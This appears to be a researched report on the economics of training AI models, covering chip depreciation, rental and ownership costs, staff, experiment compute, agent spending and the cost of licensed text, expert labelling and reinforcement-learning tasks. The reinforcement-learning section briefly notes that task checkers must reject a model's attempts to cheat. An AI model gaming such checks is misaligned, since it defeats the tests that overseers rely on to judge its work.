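Companies usually write off hardware in equal yearly amounts over a fixed period. Three of the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, lengthened that period from three or four years to six in the first half of the 2020s, according to theCUBE Research. The choice of period can change the cost of the example run by half.

| Assumption | Yearly loss on a new chip | Hardware cost of the example run |
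|---|---|---|
| Three-year life | 33% | $1.15 million |
| Cottier and colleagues' rate | 32% at the start | $1.12 million |
| Five-year life | 20% | $0.69 million |
| Six-year life | 17% | $0.58 million |

For a new chip, the research method gives about the same cost as depreciating the chip over three years. A company that applied its own six-year schedule to the same run would report about half as much. But once a chip is about two years old, the research method's 0.14 rate gives a lower cost than the six-year schedule, because the chip has already lost much of its value.

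Small changes in the depreciation schedule can change a company's annual expenses by billions of dollars. Hudson Labs, which compiles company filings, reports that Meta reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion by extending the assumed useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, which added $1.4 billion to its expenses that year.

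Investors disagree about which direction is right. Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears were overstated (Fortune, 2025).

The argument that chips have a short useful life is mostly about competition from newer chips. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), argues that chips become obsolete while they still work. It cites an NVIDIA Blackwell system that generates text four to five times faster than an H100. It also argues that heat and electrical stress wear chips out early. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) defines the end of a chip's life as the point when its revenue no longer covers its purchase, running and financing costs, and thinks this comes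 well before five or six years.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* proposed testing this argument against rental prices, which should stay high if old chips still have plenty of buyers. When the centre applied the test, prices seemed too low to support the industry's case. Rents have since risen sharply, and the same test now supports longer lifespans, at least while the shortage lasts. The electricity to run an H100 costs about 10 cents an hour, a small fraction of its rent.

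### What the 2026 shortage did to old chips

H100 rents rose nearly 60% in a year to about $3.11 an hour, according to a Silicon Data index that the newspaper 星島日報 reported in November 2026. CoreWeave, which rents out NVIDIA chips, raised prices for its A100 and H100 generations by 30–50% in one quarter. It has also signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

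Resale prices also rose in at least one market. James (2026), *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price and sold for up to $82,000. Trade restrictions caused much of the increase, so it is a poor guide to prices elsewhere.

Memory is another reason old chips keep their value. It accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. When memory is scarce, new chips cost more to make, so buyers will pay more for old ones.

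In these conditions, the ownership-cost method can understate the cost of a run. The H100 became available about four years before December 2026, so the formula values the example's $40,000 share of a cluster at $11,000. The hardware cost of the run falls to about $307,000. With electricity, the total is about 50 cents per GPU-hour, although the chip rented for about $3. If the method used actual resale prices and chips gained value during a run, the hardware cost would be zero or negative. In a shortage, the rent the owner gave up is a better measure of what the run cost.

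Rents can also rise while resale prices fall. The financial site ZeroHedge, cited by 星島日報, suspects that tighter credit explains part of the rise in rents. If lenders will advance less money against chips, some would-be buyers have to rent instead, which pushes rents up and resale prices down. By late November, the shortage of newer machines also seemed to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden recent surplus. An owner planning a run for 2027 can't safely assume that an H100 will keep its 2026 price.

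### Idle time

The method charges a run only for the hours it used, but chips lose value all the time. At the 0.14 rate, the 1,024 new chips lose about $36,000 a day whether they are training or switched off. An idle month would cost the owner nearly as much as the example run, and the only saving would be electricity.

Interruptions have the same effect on a smaller scale. If the example run lost time as Olmo 3's pretraining did, it would take 950,000 GPU-hours, and the ownership cost would rise from $1.19 million to about $1.5 million.

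Whether buying is cheaper than renting also depends on idle time. At $1.47 per hour for hardware and 10 cents for electricity, buying is cheaper than renting at $2.40 only if the chips are in use at least 64% of the time. If the rental price is $2, they must be in use 78% of the time. Renting is the better choice for a team that plans one run a year.

### Interest and buildings

Cottier and colleagues left out financing, data-centre buildings and the staff who run them. Financing is the largest omission for companies that borrow heavily. CoreWeave paid $640 million in net interest on revenue of $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In the third quarter it paid $846 million on $3.66 billion and made a loss, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Net interest was therefore 23–25% of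 revenue. Some of it was probably for machines that weren't yet generating revenue, so this percentage overstates the cost of financing an established cluster.

If the owner of the example cluster pays 10% a year on the money tied up in the hardware, that adds about $346,000 to the run. An owner who pays in cash has a similar cost, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere.

Buildings add less to the cost of a run than servers and networks do because they last longer. In 2026, Epoch AI published a cost model for a one-gigawatt data centre owned by a large US technology company. It converts the purchase price of each asset into an equal yearly charge that covers wear and the return on capital. The charge is 24% of the price for servers and networks, and 13% for buildings. Epoch AI estimates buildings and other costs at $14 billion per gigawatt, which makes the example run's share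 about $201,000. Maintenance, staff and other running costs add about $34,000.

The table adds these costs to the example run in two ways. The first column keeps the 0.14 rate for new chips and adds interest separately. The second replaces both with Epoch AI's level yearly charge.

| Cost of the example run | Fast early depreciation | Level yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware value lost | $1,116,000 | $831,000, including return on capital |
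| Return on capital at 10% | $346,000 | – |
| Buildings and land | $201,000 | $201,000 |
| Electricity | $76,000 | $76,000 |
| Maintenance, staff and other | $34,000 | $34,000 |
| Total | $1,773,000 | $1,142,000 |

The second total is close to the original estimate of $1.19 million, although it covers far more. Cottier and colleagues left out some costs but used fast early depreciation, and for new chips the two roughly cancel. An earlier version of Epoch AI's model, based on H100 servers, supports the lower total. It put the full cost at $10.8 million a year per megawatt, or about $1.57 per GPU-hour, which comes to $1.2 million for the example run.

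Server lifetime still matters more than any of the added items. In the one-gigawatt model, the yearly cost is about $13 billion if computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

### Why rental estimates came out twice as high

Providers' idle time explains part of the twofold gap that Cottier and colleagues found between rental and ownership estimates. A provider with costs of $1.57 an hour that rents out its chips 75% of the time has to charge about $2.10 to break even. Profit margins vary more, so the same rental price can include different amounts of profit. AWS's operating margin across all its services was 38% in the third quarter of 2024, according to figures in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. CoreWeave (2026) reported an adjusted operating margin of 5% for the second quarter of 2026, down from 16% a year earlier,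 and interest turned that profit into a loss.

The rest of the gap comes from costs that an owner has to pay but the ownership method omits, so the true cost to an owner probably lies between the two estimates. For the example run at late-November prices, renting would cost $2.2 million and the ownership method gives $1.19 million, nearly the same ratio as in the paper. At $2 an hour, the ratio was less than 1.3.

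Records for the two models with independent cost data also suggest that the ownership method underestimates costs. For BLOOM, Cottier and colleagues estimated an ownership cost of $0.8–0.9 million, below the roughly $1.2 million implied by the project's budget. For OPT-175B, the ownership estimate was $0.7 million, 65% below the total in Meta's log. The OPT-175B gap probably overstates the method's error somewhat, because the log's hourly rate looks more like a rental price than the cost of owning an A100.

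## What do staff and experiments add to the final run?

The example run costs about $1.5 million at rental prices, or $1.19 million by the ownership-cost method. Both figures exclude the cost of working out what to train. Staff design the model and choose its training text and settings, and they test many of these choices by training other models first, which takes more computing.

Cottier and colleagues estimated both costs for four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra.

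### Pricing the people

Staff cost is the product of four numbers:

Staff cost = contributors × share of a full-time job × yearly pay × years of development

The contributors are the people listed in the model's own paper, and development runs from the first experiments to publication. The count leaves out operations staff and data-centre workers. Developers don't publish how much time each person gave, so for three of the models Cottier and colleagues assumed 5% to 80% of a full-time job, with 20% as the middle value. Google's paper groups contributors by role, so for Gemini Ultra they assumed a different share for each role.

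The pay figures came from two websites that collect salary data, one for Google's software engineers and the other for AI jobs at many companies. Base salaries are about $150,000 a year, and taxes and benefits add 25–40% to that. Company shares add another $35,000 to $490,000 a year. The median total is $330,000 a year, with a 90% range of $210,000 to $690,000.

GPT-4's paper lists 284 contributors. At the middle values, with each giving about 20% of their time, they equal about 57 full-time people and cost $18.7 million per year of development. The cost would be $4.7 million a year if each gave 5% of their time and $75 million if each gave 80%. Cottier and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty by drawing random values from each range and reporting the median result.

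| Share of development cost | With equity | Without equity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the staff range without equity is 21–33%. A team checking whether its money will last can leave equity out, because a company pays no cash when it gives shares to employees. Its investors should include equity, because each new share reduces the percentage of the company they own.

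The staff share also depends on how the estimator prices the chips. Cottier and colleagues' figure of 29–49%, including equity, is based on the cost of owning the chips. Their cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high. Doubling the hardware and energy costs would lower the staff share to about 17–32%. An estimator who uses rental prices and then applies the 29–49% share will therefore probably overstate the labour cost.

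### The trouble with author lists

The share of time is the least reliable number in the formula, because an author list shows who contributed but not how much. Gemini Ultra had 941 listed contributors, more than three times as many as GPT-4. Staff made up 49% of its total cost, the highest share of the four models, and Cottier and colleagues thought this was unusually high. It is high partly because Google's own chips cost it less than NVIDIA's would, which makes hardware a smaller part of the total. But the long contributor list probably inflated the figure too.

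Of the 941 people, 428 appear under the general heading "Contributors". Cottier and colleagues assumed that each of them spent about 1% of a full-time job on the project, which adds up to roughly four full-time people and costs $1.4 million a year. If the true share were 10%, they would cost $14 million a year. The list gives no basis for choosing between 1% and 10%. Cottier and colleagues suspected that their estimate was too high even at 1%, so the shares they assumed for the other 513 people may be too large as well.

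Companies also differ in whom they list. One may credit everyone who helped to run the cluster, while another names only the core team, and the formula counts the longer list as more labour. Pay is also uncertain, because OpenAI was a small company when it built GPT-3 and the value of its shares at that time is hard to establish.

The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is more informative because both came from OpenAI. The number of contributors rose about 11-fold, from 25 to 284, and the hardware cost of development about 22-fold, from $4 million to $90 million. Cottier and colleagues found that the staff share hardly changed. If pay and the share of time each person spent were the same, this implies that GPT-4 took about twice as long to develop. They advised against using the range to predict the staff share of later models, since it rests on four cases.

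### What the experiments are for

A training recipe is the full set of choices behind a run, including the arrangement of layers, the mix of text and the learning rate. Researchers can rarely work out the best choices from theory, so they train small models to compare the options. They then test the promising ones at larger sizes, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, or may make its training fail. Developers often call the last and largest of these tests derisking runs.

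Two academic papers from 2026 report their computing use in enough detail to follow this process, though at a much smaller scale than a commercial model.

*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) studies how much training text to take from each subject area. It trains hundreds of tiny models, each on a different random mix, and fits a formula that predicts performance from the mix. Training a model with 30 million parameters took 0.2 GPU-hours, so training 512 of them took about 100. In a test with 288 subject areas, the formula fitted to these models also predicted how models with 60 and 100 million parameters would rank, with a correlation of at least 0.95. With random mixes chosen in the usual way, the correlation was at most 0.42. Cheap trials can therefore replace larger ones, but nearly all of the money can be wasted if the set of trials is poorly designed.

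Baniecki and colleagues calculate that training 512 of the smallest models would add only 4% to the cost of pretraining a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. For their own model of that size, they used trial models with about 100 million parameters, because they wanted it to do well at code and mathematics and thought very small models would learn these too poorly to give a useful signal. Each set of 512 trials took about 1,330 GPU-hours, which added 78% to the 1,700 GPU-hours for one run of the 4-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens.

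In *DeepLoop*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a new rule for training models that pass text through the same layers several times. To tune an exponent in the rule, they tried seven values with five random starting points each. Each trial lasted 90 minutes on four chips, so the 35 trials took about 210 GPU-hours, not counting relaunched trials. In 17 of the 35, the model never did better than guessing each token by how common it is. Low values of the exponent gave slightly better results when training worked but usually made it fail, so the team used the failed runs to find how low the exponent could go.

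They then compared the new rule with the standard design at two model sizes. The larger size took about 2,800 of the 3,700 GPU-hours for the main experiments. Tests close to full size usually account for most of the cost, even when there are few of them.

Both teams also reported the computing they used for work that didn't reach the paper. Li and colleagues used about 7,000 GPU-hours on variants and benchmark tests they left out, for a total of about 10,700. Baniecki and colleagues used about 34,000 GPU-hours on the experiments they published and 51,000 on the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs. The published runs made up about a third of the computing in Li's project and two thirds in Baniecki's.

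### A multiplier for development compute

Commercial developers rarely publish the total compute used to develop a model, so Cottier and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the compute of the final run by a factor. They assumed that this factor, which covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning as well as the final run, is between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, this raised the estimated cost from $40 million to about $90 million.

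The factor rests on four pieces of evidence:

- **GPT-3.** OpenAI's paper describes smaller versions of the model, and training them took 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 14% as much as the main run. The true total must be higher, because this leaves out every failure and unpublished experiment.
- **BLOOM.** Smaller models took about 63% of the project's compute, so the total was about 2.7 times the final run.
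- **OPT-175B.** Meta's team estimated that the total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run.
- **Meta as a whole.** Across the company's AI systems, one published estimate put experimentation at half as much compute as training. The training part included some tuning and retraining, so the factor for a final run would be above 1.5.

Cottier and colleagues gave more weight to the last three and chose a middle value close to 2. They had no direct evidence for the upper limit of 4. They thought it plausible that a developer might need several large experiments before the run.

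The cases come from 2020 to 2022, and two of them, OPT-175B and BLOOM, were partly attempts to reproduce what GPT-3 had shown to be possible. A team that follows a known design can skip much of the exploration. For DBRX, Databricks spent five times as much on its cluster as the final run cost, which is already outside the range. However, its team was inexperienced, and some of that money paid for idle time.

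### How much research compute reaches a final run

Newer evidence comes from comparing a company's total spending on research compute in a year with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models it released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) did this for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

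| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

All three multiples are above the top of Cottier and colleagues' range, partly because they cover more kinds of work. The factor from Cottier and colleagues covers work on one model, while a company's research compute is also used for basic research, generating artificial training text, models it never releases and early work on the next generation. If a company is growing quickly, that early work may cost a lot compared with this year's final runs.

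### How the shares were estimated

A company pays for the computing behind a model months before releasing it. Denain and Wu therefore compared each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in 2025.

The length of this delay matters a lot for a fast-growing company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, or 32% a quarter. If it grew that fast in 2024 and the true delay was two quarters, the matching research bill would be about 25% smaller, and OpenAI's share would rise from 9.6% to nearly 13%.

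To price the final runs, Denain and Wu used the rental-price method with ranges instead of single values. They assumed the peak speed of the H800 (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips), a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. They then drew random values from these ranges 50,000 times and calculated the total cost each time.

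Each draw used the same utilisation and price for all of a company's models. This is sensible because a company that pays high prices for one run probably pays them for the others. With separate draws for each model, high and low values would partly cancel, and the result would look more certain than it is.

With the middle values of these ranges, about 23% utilisation and $2.12 per GPU-hour, the example run would cost $2.8 million instead of $1.5 million. Denain and Wu's assumptions put the cost of final runs fairly high. At 40% utilisation, the final run's share of MiniMax's spending would fall from 22.6% to about 13%, so the finding that final runs are a minority of spending doesn't depend on optimistic assumptions about their cost.

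Reinforcement learning is harder to price, and the article gives two ranges for its utilisation, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are 10% and 3.2%, so the same reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much at the appendix's midpoint. In the example run, the 10 million rollouts considered earlier would take about 135,000 GPU-hours at 10% utilisation and 426,000 at 3.2%. The whole final run, including pretraining, would be a third larger at the lower utilisation. Without knowing which range the simulation used, a reader can't tell whether the published shares should be higher for models with a lot of reinforcement learning.

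### How far to trust the three shares

The OpenAI estimate has the weakest data on spending. It relies on documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw, so its figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. According to Epoch AI, the documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which means that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, and added the training compute to reach $5 billion. With a spread of three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8%. If OpenAI had charged the whole research cost to 2024, the share would be 12%.

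The other half of the OpenAI calculation depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $390 million, roughly four fifths of the total for all final runs. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-4.5 by a few months, final runs' share for 2024 would have been a few per cent, even if the company had worked in the same way.

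A single model matters nearly as much for MiniMax. Hailuo 02, which generates video, cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million. Denain and Wu describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, although it is more than half of the $32 million that the 22.6% share implies. The difference may arise because medians of skewed ranges generally don't add up. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4–23.5%. This is somewhat too low, because the calculation still includes the research done for Hailuo.

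Z.ai's share is probably too high because its disclosed figure covers fees for outside computing services, and the company also owns and leases some equipment. Adding the cost of research done on that equipment would raise the total and lower the share.

Denain and Wu also note that these are shares of money, and that shares of arithmetic would differ. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a long final run does, because chips wait between jobs and some jobs fail. If final runs took 10% of the money and reached 30% utilisation, while everything else averaged 15%, final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP. A law that counts the final run's operations would therefore cover a larger share of a company's research than one that counts its dollars.

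Denain and Wu concluded that three uncertain cases can't settle whether companies behind the leaders need fewer experiments. They might be expected to, because they can learn from the leaders' publications, train on text the leaders' models produce, or know that a goal is achievable. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude for training. But the difference mostly disappears when the video model is excluded, and Z.ai, also behind the leaders, has a share close to OpenAI's.

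The share of the cost that goes to exploration matters for policy as well as for budgets. If exploration is most of the cost, a rival that learns what worked can build a similar model for a fraction of what the leader spent, and the leader's spending protects it less than one might expect from the total.

More recent totals aren't broken down this way. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending includes running its models for customers, so it is only an upper limit on research compute. OpenAI spent about a quarter of its compute budget on serving users in 2024, but that proportion probably doesn't apply here, because Anthropic's customer business in 2026 is much larger than OpenAI's was then.

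### Dividing shared research among models

The multiples above describe whole companies. Estimating one model's development cost requires deciding how much of the shared research to assign to it, and no method is clearly right.

The simplest rule divides research costs among models in proportion to the cost of their final runs. For OpenAI in 2024, it would add about $9.40 of other computing costs to each dollar spent on a final run. The rule can understate the cost of models with cheap final runs. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and its successors, added post-training to existing models, and Epoch AI assumed that this took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. The rule would assign them little of the research cost, although learning to train a model to reason probably took a large part of it. Denain and Wu count the underlying model only once, which is correct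 for a company's total but shrinks the later model's share further, because only the post-training counts as its final run.

The $141 million could also be divided by revenue. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, so it would be assigned about $46 million. Dividing by final-run compute would assign it $56 million to $80 million, depending on whether its share is 40% or the 56% implied by the dollar figures. But nobody knows a model's revenue until after its release, and a model that fails commercially would appear to have cost almost nothing to develop.

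Research also stays useful after the year a company pays for it. In its accounts, OpenAI spreads the cost of research compute over several years, much as it would the cost of a machine. A technique discovered in 2024 may improve every model until something replaces it, so charging its full cost to the 2024 models overstates their cost and understates the cost of later ones. The period is hard to choose because a discovery has no resale price from which to estimate how quickly it loses value.

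When a company is deciding whether to start a particular run, the relevant cost is what it would save by cancelling: the final run, the remaining tests and the time of the people involved. Past research doesn't count, because that money has been spent either way. An investor asking whether the whole business can pay for itself has to include all research spending, since every dollar must be recovered from some model. It is safer to compare total research spending with total revenue than to do this model by model.

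### AI agents as a research cost

Researchers now use AI agents, programs in which a model carries out multi-step tasks such as writing code or starting experiments. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, nearly twice the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues used for a year's pay. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day. A year at that rate would cost $5.75 million, about 17 times the $330,000 in pay.

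The pay figure comes from older salary data, and researchers at OpenAI may earn far more. List prices include the seller's profit, which OpenAI doesn't pay to itself. Epoch AI thought a 50% margin on running models was plausible for OpenAI in 2024. If the margin is similar now, the median researcher's agents would cost the company about $300,000 a year, close to the pay figure. When chips are scarce, though, the list price may be the better measure, because OpenAI could have sold the same computing to customers.

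Also, no one has yet spent $2,400 a day for a full year. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that the researchers' usage, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about once a month. When spending doubles monthly, the latest month accounts for about half of the total to date. At 21 working days, the latest month comes to about $50,000 for the median researcher, so the past year comes to roughly $100,000. For a model developed mostly in early 2026, agents were probably a minor cost. For one in development now, they could cost more than the staff, and a budget based on last year's usage would be far too low.

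Agents can also replace some of the labour in the staff formula. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, work that otherwise keeps engineers on call day and night. They failed at about three quarters of the harder coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users. But agents can add costs, because researchers who can start experiments more easily will probably start more of them, and each one uses chips.

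An estimator must avoid counting the cost of agents twice. OpenAI's agents run on computing it already pays for, so if its research total includes that computing, a separate line for agents would duplicate it. A developer that buys access to another company's model gets a separate bill, which belongs in the budget as its own item. Author lists don't show what agents cost in either case. The formula would underestimate the cost of a small team that uses agents heavily, since its real cost per person might be two or three times higher.

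### A development budget for the example run

The table assumes that ten people work full time for a year on the example run, including the experiments, and that the developer rents its chips at $2 per GPU-hour. It uses the median multiplier of 2.2 and the median pay of $330,000.

| Component | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 758,000 GPU-hours | $1.5 million |
| Experiments, failures and evaluation | 1.2 times the final run | $1.8 million |
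| Staff | 10 people for a year | $3.3 million |
| Total before agents and data | | $6.6 million |
| Agents at OpenAI's median rate | $600,000 per person at list prices | $6.0 million |

The total before agents is more than four times the cost of the final run. Staff make up half of it, slightly above the 29–49% range, because the run is small compared with those Cottier and colleagues studied. A team needs a certain number of skilled people whether it trains on 1,000 chips or 10,000, so labour tends to be a larger share of the cost of small projects. With the same compute, a team of four to nine people would bring the staff share within the range.

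The experiments are the most uncertain item. They would cost $0.3 million with a multiplier of 1.2 and $4.5 million with a multiplier of 4. The company-wide ratios would give much more, from $5.2 million at MiniMax's share to about $14 million at OpenAI's, but a developer training one mid-sized model with a published recipe has little reason to spend like a company that is also developing future models. The agents are optional. A small team that used a tenth as much as OpenAI's median researcher would pay $0.6 million, and one that matched that researcher's use would nearly double its budget.

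## What does the training data cost?

The $6.6 million development budget for the example run leaves out the cost of its 6 trillion training tokens. Developers acquire text by copying web pages, buying licences or settling lawsuits, then process it by removing junk and duplicates and converting scanned pages. For post-training, they also pay people to write or judge examples, and they build or buy tasks for reinforcement learning. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens that often cost almost nothing each, while post-training uses far fewer examples, each of which can cost hundreds of dollars.

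### Acquiring text

Most pretraining text comes from the public web. Programs called crawlers copy it, and the non-profit Common Crawl gives its copies away, so a small developer may pay only to store and move the files.

Books, newspapers and large forums cost more because their owners can refuse access or sue. Reddit reported in its 2024 prospectus that its data-licensing contracts, which ran for two to three years, were worth $203 million in total. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20–25 million a year. Contracts like this can also let a company show articles to its users, in which case only part of the price is a training cost.

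Anthropic is paying a much larger sum, $1.5 billion, to settle a lawsuit over books it downloaded from pirate libraries. A federal judge approved the settlement in July 2026. It covers 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each before legal fees (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Authors and publishers began to receive a first instalment of $2,203.56 per work in late November (Faisal, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, 2026).

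The works listed in the settlement contain only about 58 billion tokens, or 1% of the example run's training text, assuming an average of 90,000 words per book and about three-quarters of a word per token.

The $1.5 billion is also a poor guide to the price of books, because Anthropic paid it over how it obtained them. A judge had ruled earlier in the case that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate sites (AP, 2026). The same ruling allowed Anthropic to buy millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scan them, as it had done. At an illustrative $10 per used copy, the listed works would have cost about $5 million.

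Unlike a licence, the settlement only resolves claims about Anthropic's past copying. Under the court's order, the owners can still sue over what its models write and over anything it did on or after 25 August 2025. According to the official notice, a court could award between $200 and $150,000 per work, or $96 million to $72 billion for the whole list. The final amount reflects how both sides judged their chances at trial. Veltman's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) reports that some authors consider it small compensation, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) records several appeals.

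A developer planning a budget can use the settlement mainly as evidence of how large a legal risk can become. It equals about a fifth of the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025 (Kanchwala, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*).

### Processing it

Raw web text is full of menus, advertising and copies of the same page. Developers remove duplicates by comparing short fingerprints of each document, which ordinary processors can do cheaply. Quality filtering costs more when a model has to score every document.

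We can roughly estimate the cost of scoring from its FLOP count. Suppose the developer in the example run keeps one token in ten, so a scoring model with 1 billion parameters has to read 60 trillion tokens. Reading takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 11% of the FLOP used in the training run. At 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, this costs about $170,000. A scoring model a tenth of the size would reduce the cost to $17,000.

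Turning scanned pages into text requires a model. The Allen Institute for AI reported in 2025 that its olmOCR software could do this for less than $200 per million PDF pages. At 300 pages a book, converting all the works in the Anthropic settlement would cost under $30,000, not counting buying and scanning them. The right to use a text can therefore cost many thousands of times more than the computing needed to convert it.

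Idahl argues in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* that open projects should put 80% or more of their development compute into data. The argument rests on reports that better filtering, curation and synthetic text make training 6–9 times more efficient.

A project that uses 80% of its compute on data has a fifth left for training. If each remaining hour is worth 6–9 times as much, the result is equivalent to 1.2–1.8 times the original compute, but below a fivefold gain the project loses. A team may also be able to get much of the gain without doing this work, by downloading text that someone else has already filtered. Idahl makes a stronger argument for the long term, that good data carries over to later models while individual models are often out of date within months. A team planning several models could spread the data work across all of them.

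### Paying people

Post-training needs examples of good answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers used to buy these from large pools of low-paid workers. They now also hire specialists, because a model that already writes fluent legal prose can learn little about law from someone without legal training. Recruiters have offered lawyers $400 an hour for this work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

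The developer pays more than the expert receives. Mercor, which supplies experts to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% in a year. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information's account of a financial document, reports that about 91% of that revenue came from model developers and that Mercor passes on roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. If the same split applied to a lawyer paid $400 an hour, the developer would pay about $600 an hour.

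Mercor is one of several such suppliers. Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Forbes, as cited by 虎嗅. Developers spend far more on computing than on these suppliers. Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mercor's revenue from all its customers in those six months was about 7% of that amount.

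Data may take a larger share of the budget at companies with less computing power. The six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That is an average of about $83 million each, while MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025. The comparison is loose because budgets grew quickly in 2026 and the developers probably don't spend equal amounts.

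虎嗅 puts China's whole budget for high-end data at one to two billion yuan (roughly $150–300 million), which is less than Forbes's figure for American suppliers alone. The two may define the category differently, since 虎嗅 counts only core, advanced data and Forbes includes a broader range of services.

A high price doesn't guarantee careful work. 虎嗅 describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, and the workers at the end earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. They labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Buyers now check suppliers by training a model with and without each one's data and comparing the results. These extra training runs make the data more expensive, but they are counted in the computing budget.

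### Building tasks for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning task has three parts: an instruction, an isolated environment such as a copy of a software project, and a program that checks whether the model succeeded. The instruction is usually the easy part to write, because the checker has to accept every correct solution and reject attempts to cheat, and the environment has to behave the same way every time over thousands of runs.

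Prices are hard to find because most contracts are private. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the technology outlet 硅星人, reports prices quoted by people in the Chinese industry. They quoted 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150–440) for a record of how a real user worked through a task, and around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete recording of a complex job. These are asking prices for recordings, which a developer still has to turn into tasks with checkers, so they may understate the price of a finished task.

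Even so, ten thousand of the cheaper recordings would cost between $1.5 million and $4.4 million. The example run's computing costs $1.5 million.

Xiaomi's reinforcement learning runs give a sense of how many tasks a developer needs. Each run had 30 steps of 1,568 tasks, or about 47,000 tasks per run. If all 47,000 had been different and Xiaomi had paid 1,000 yuan for each, they would have cost nearly $7 million, twice the published computing cost of both runs. Xiaomi probably paid less, since it didn't buy all of its tasks and could reuse them.

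Faulty tasks raise the effective price. 硅星人 cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems that developers relied on to compare models. Of the 138 problems examined, 59.4% had substantial flaws, and OpenAI stopped using the set. If purchased tasks were flawed at the same rate, each usable one would cost about two and a half times its list price.

The largest developers may spend much more. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. The company's actual spending may have been higher or lower.

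### Synthetic data

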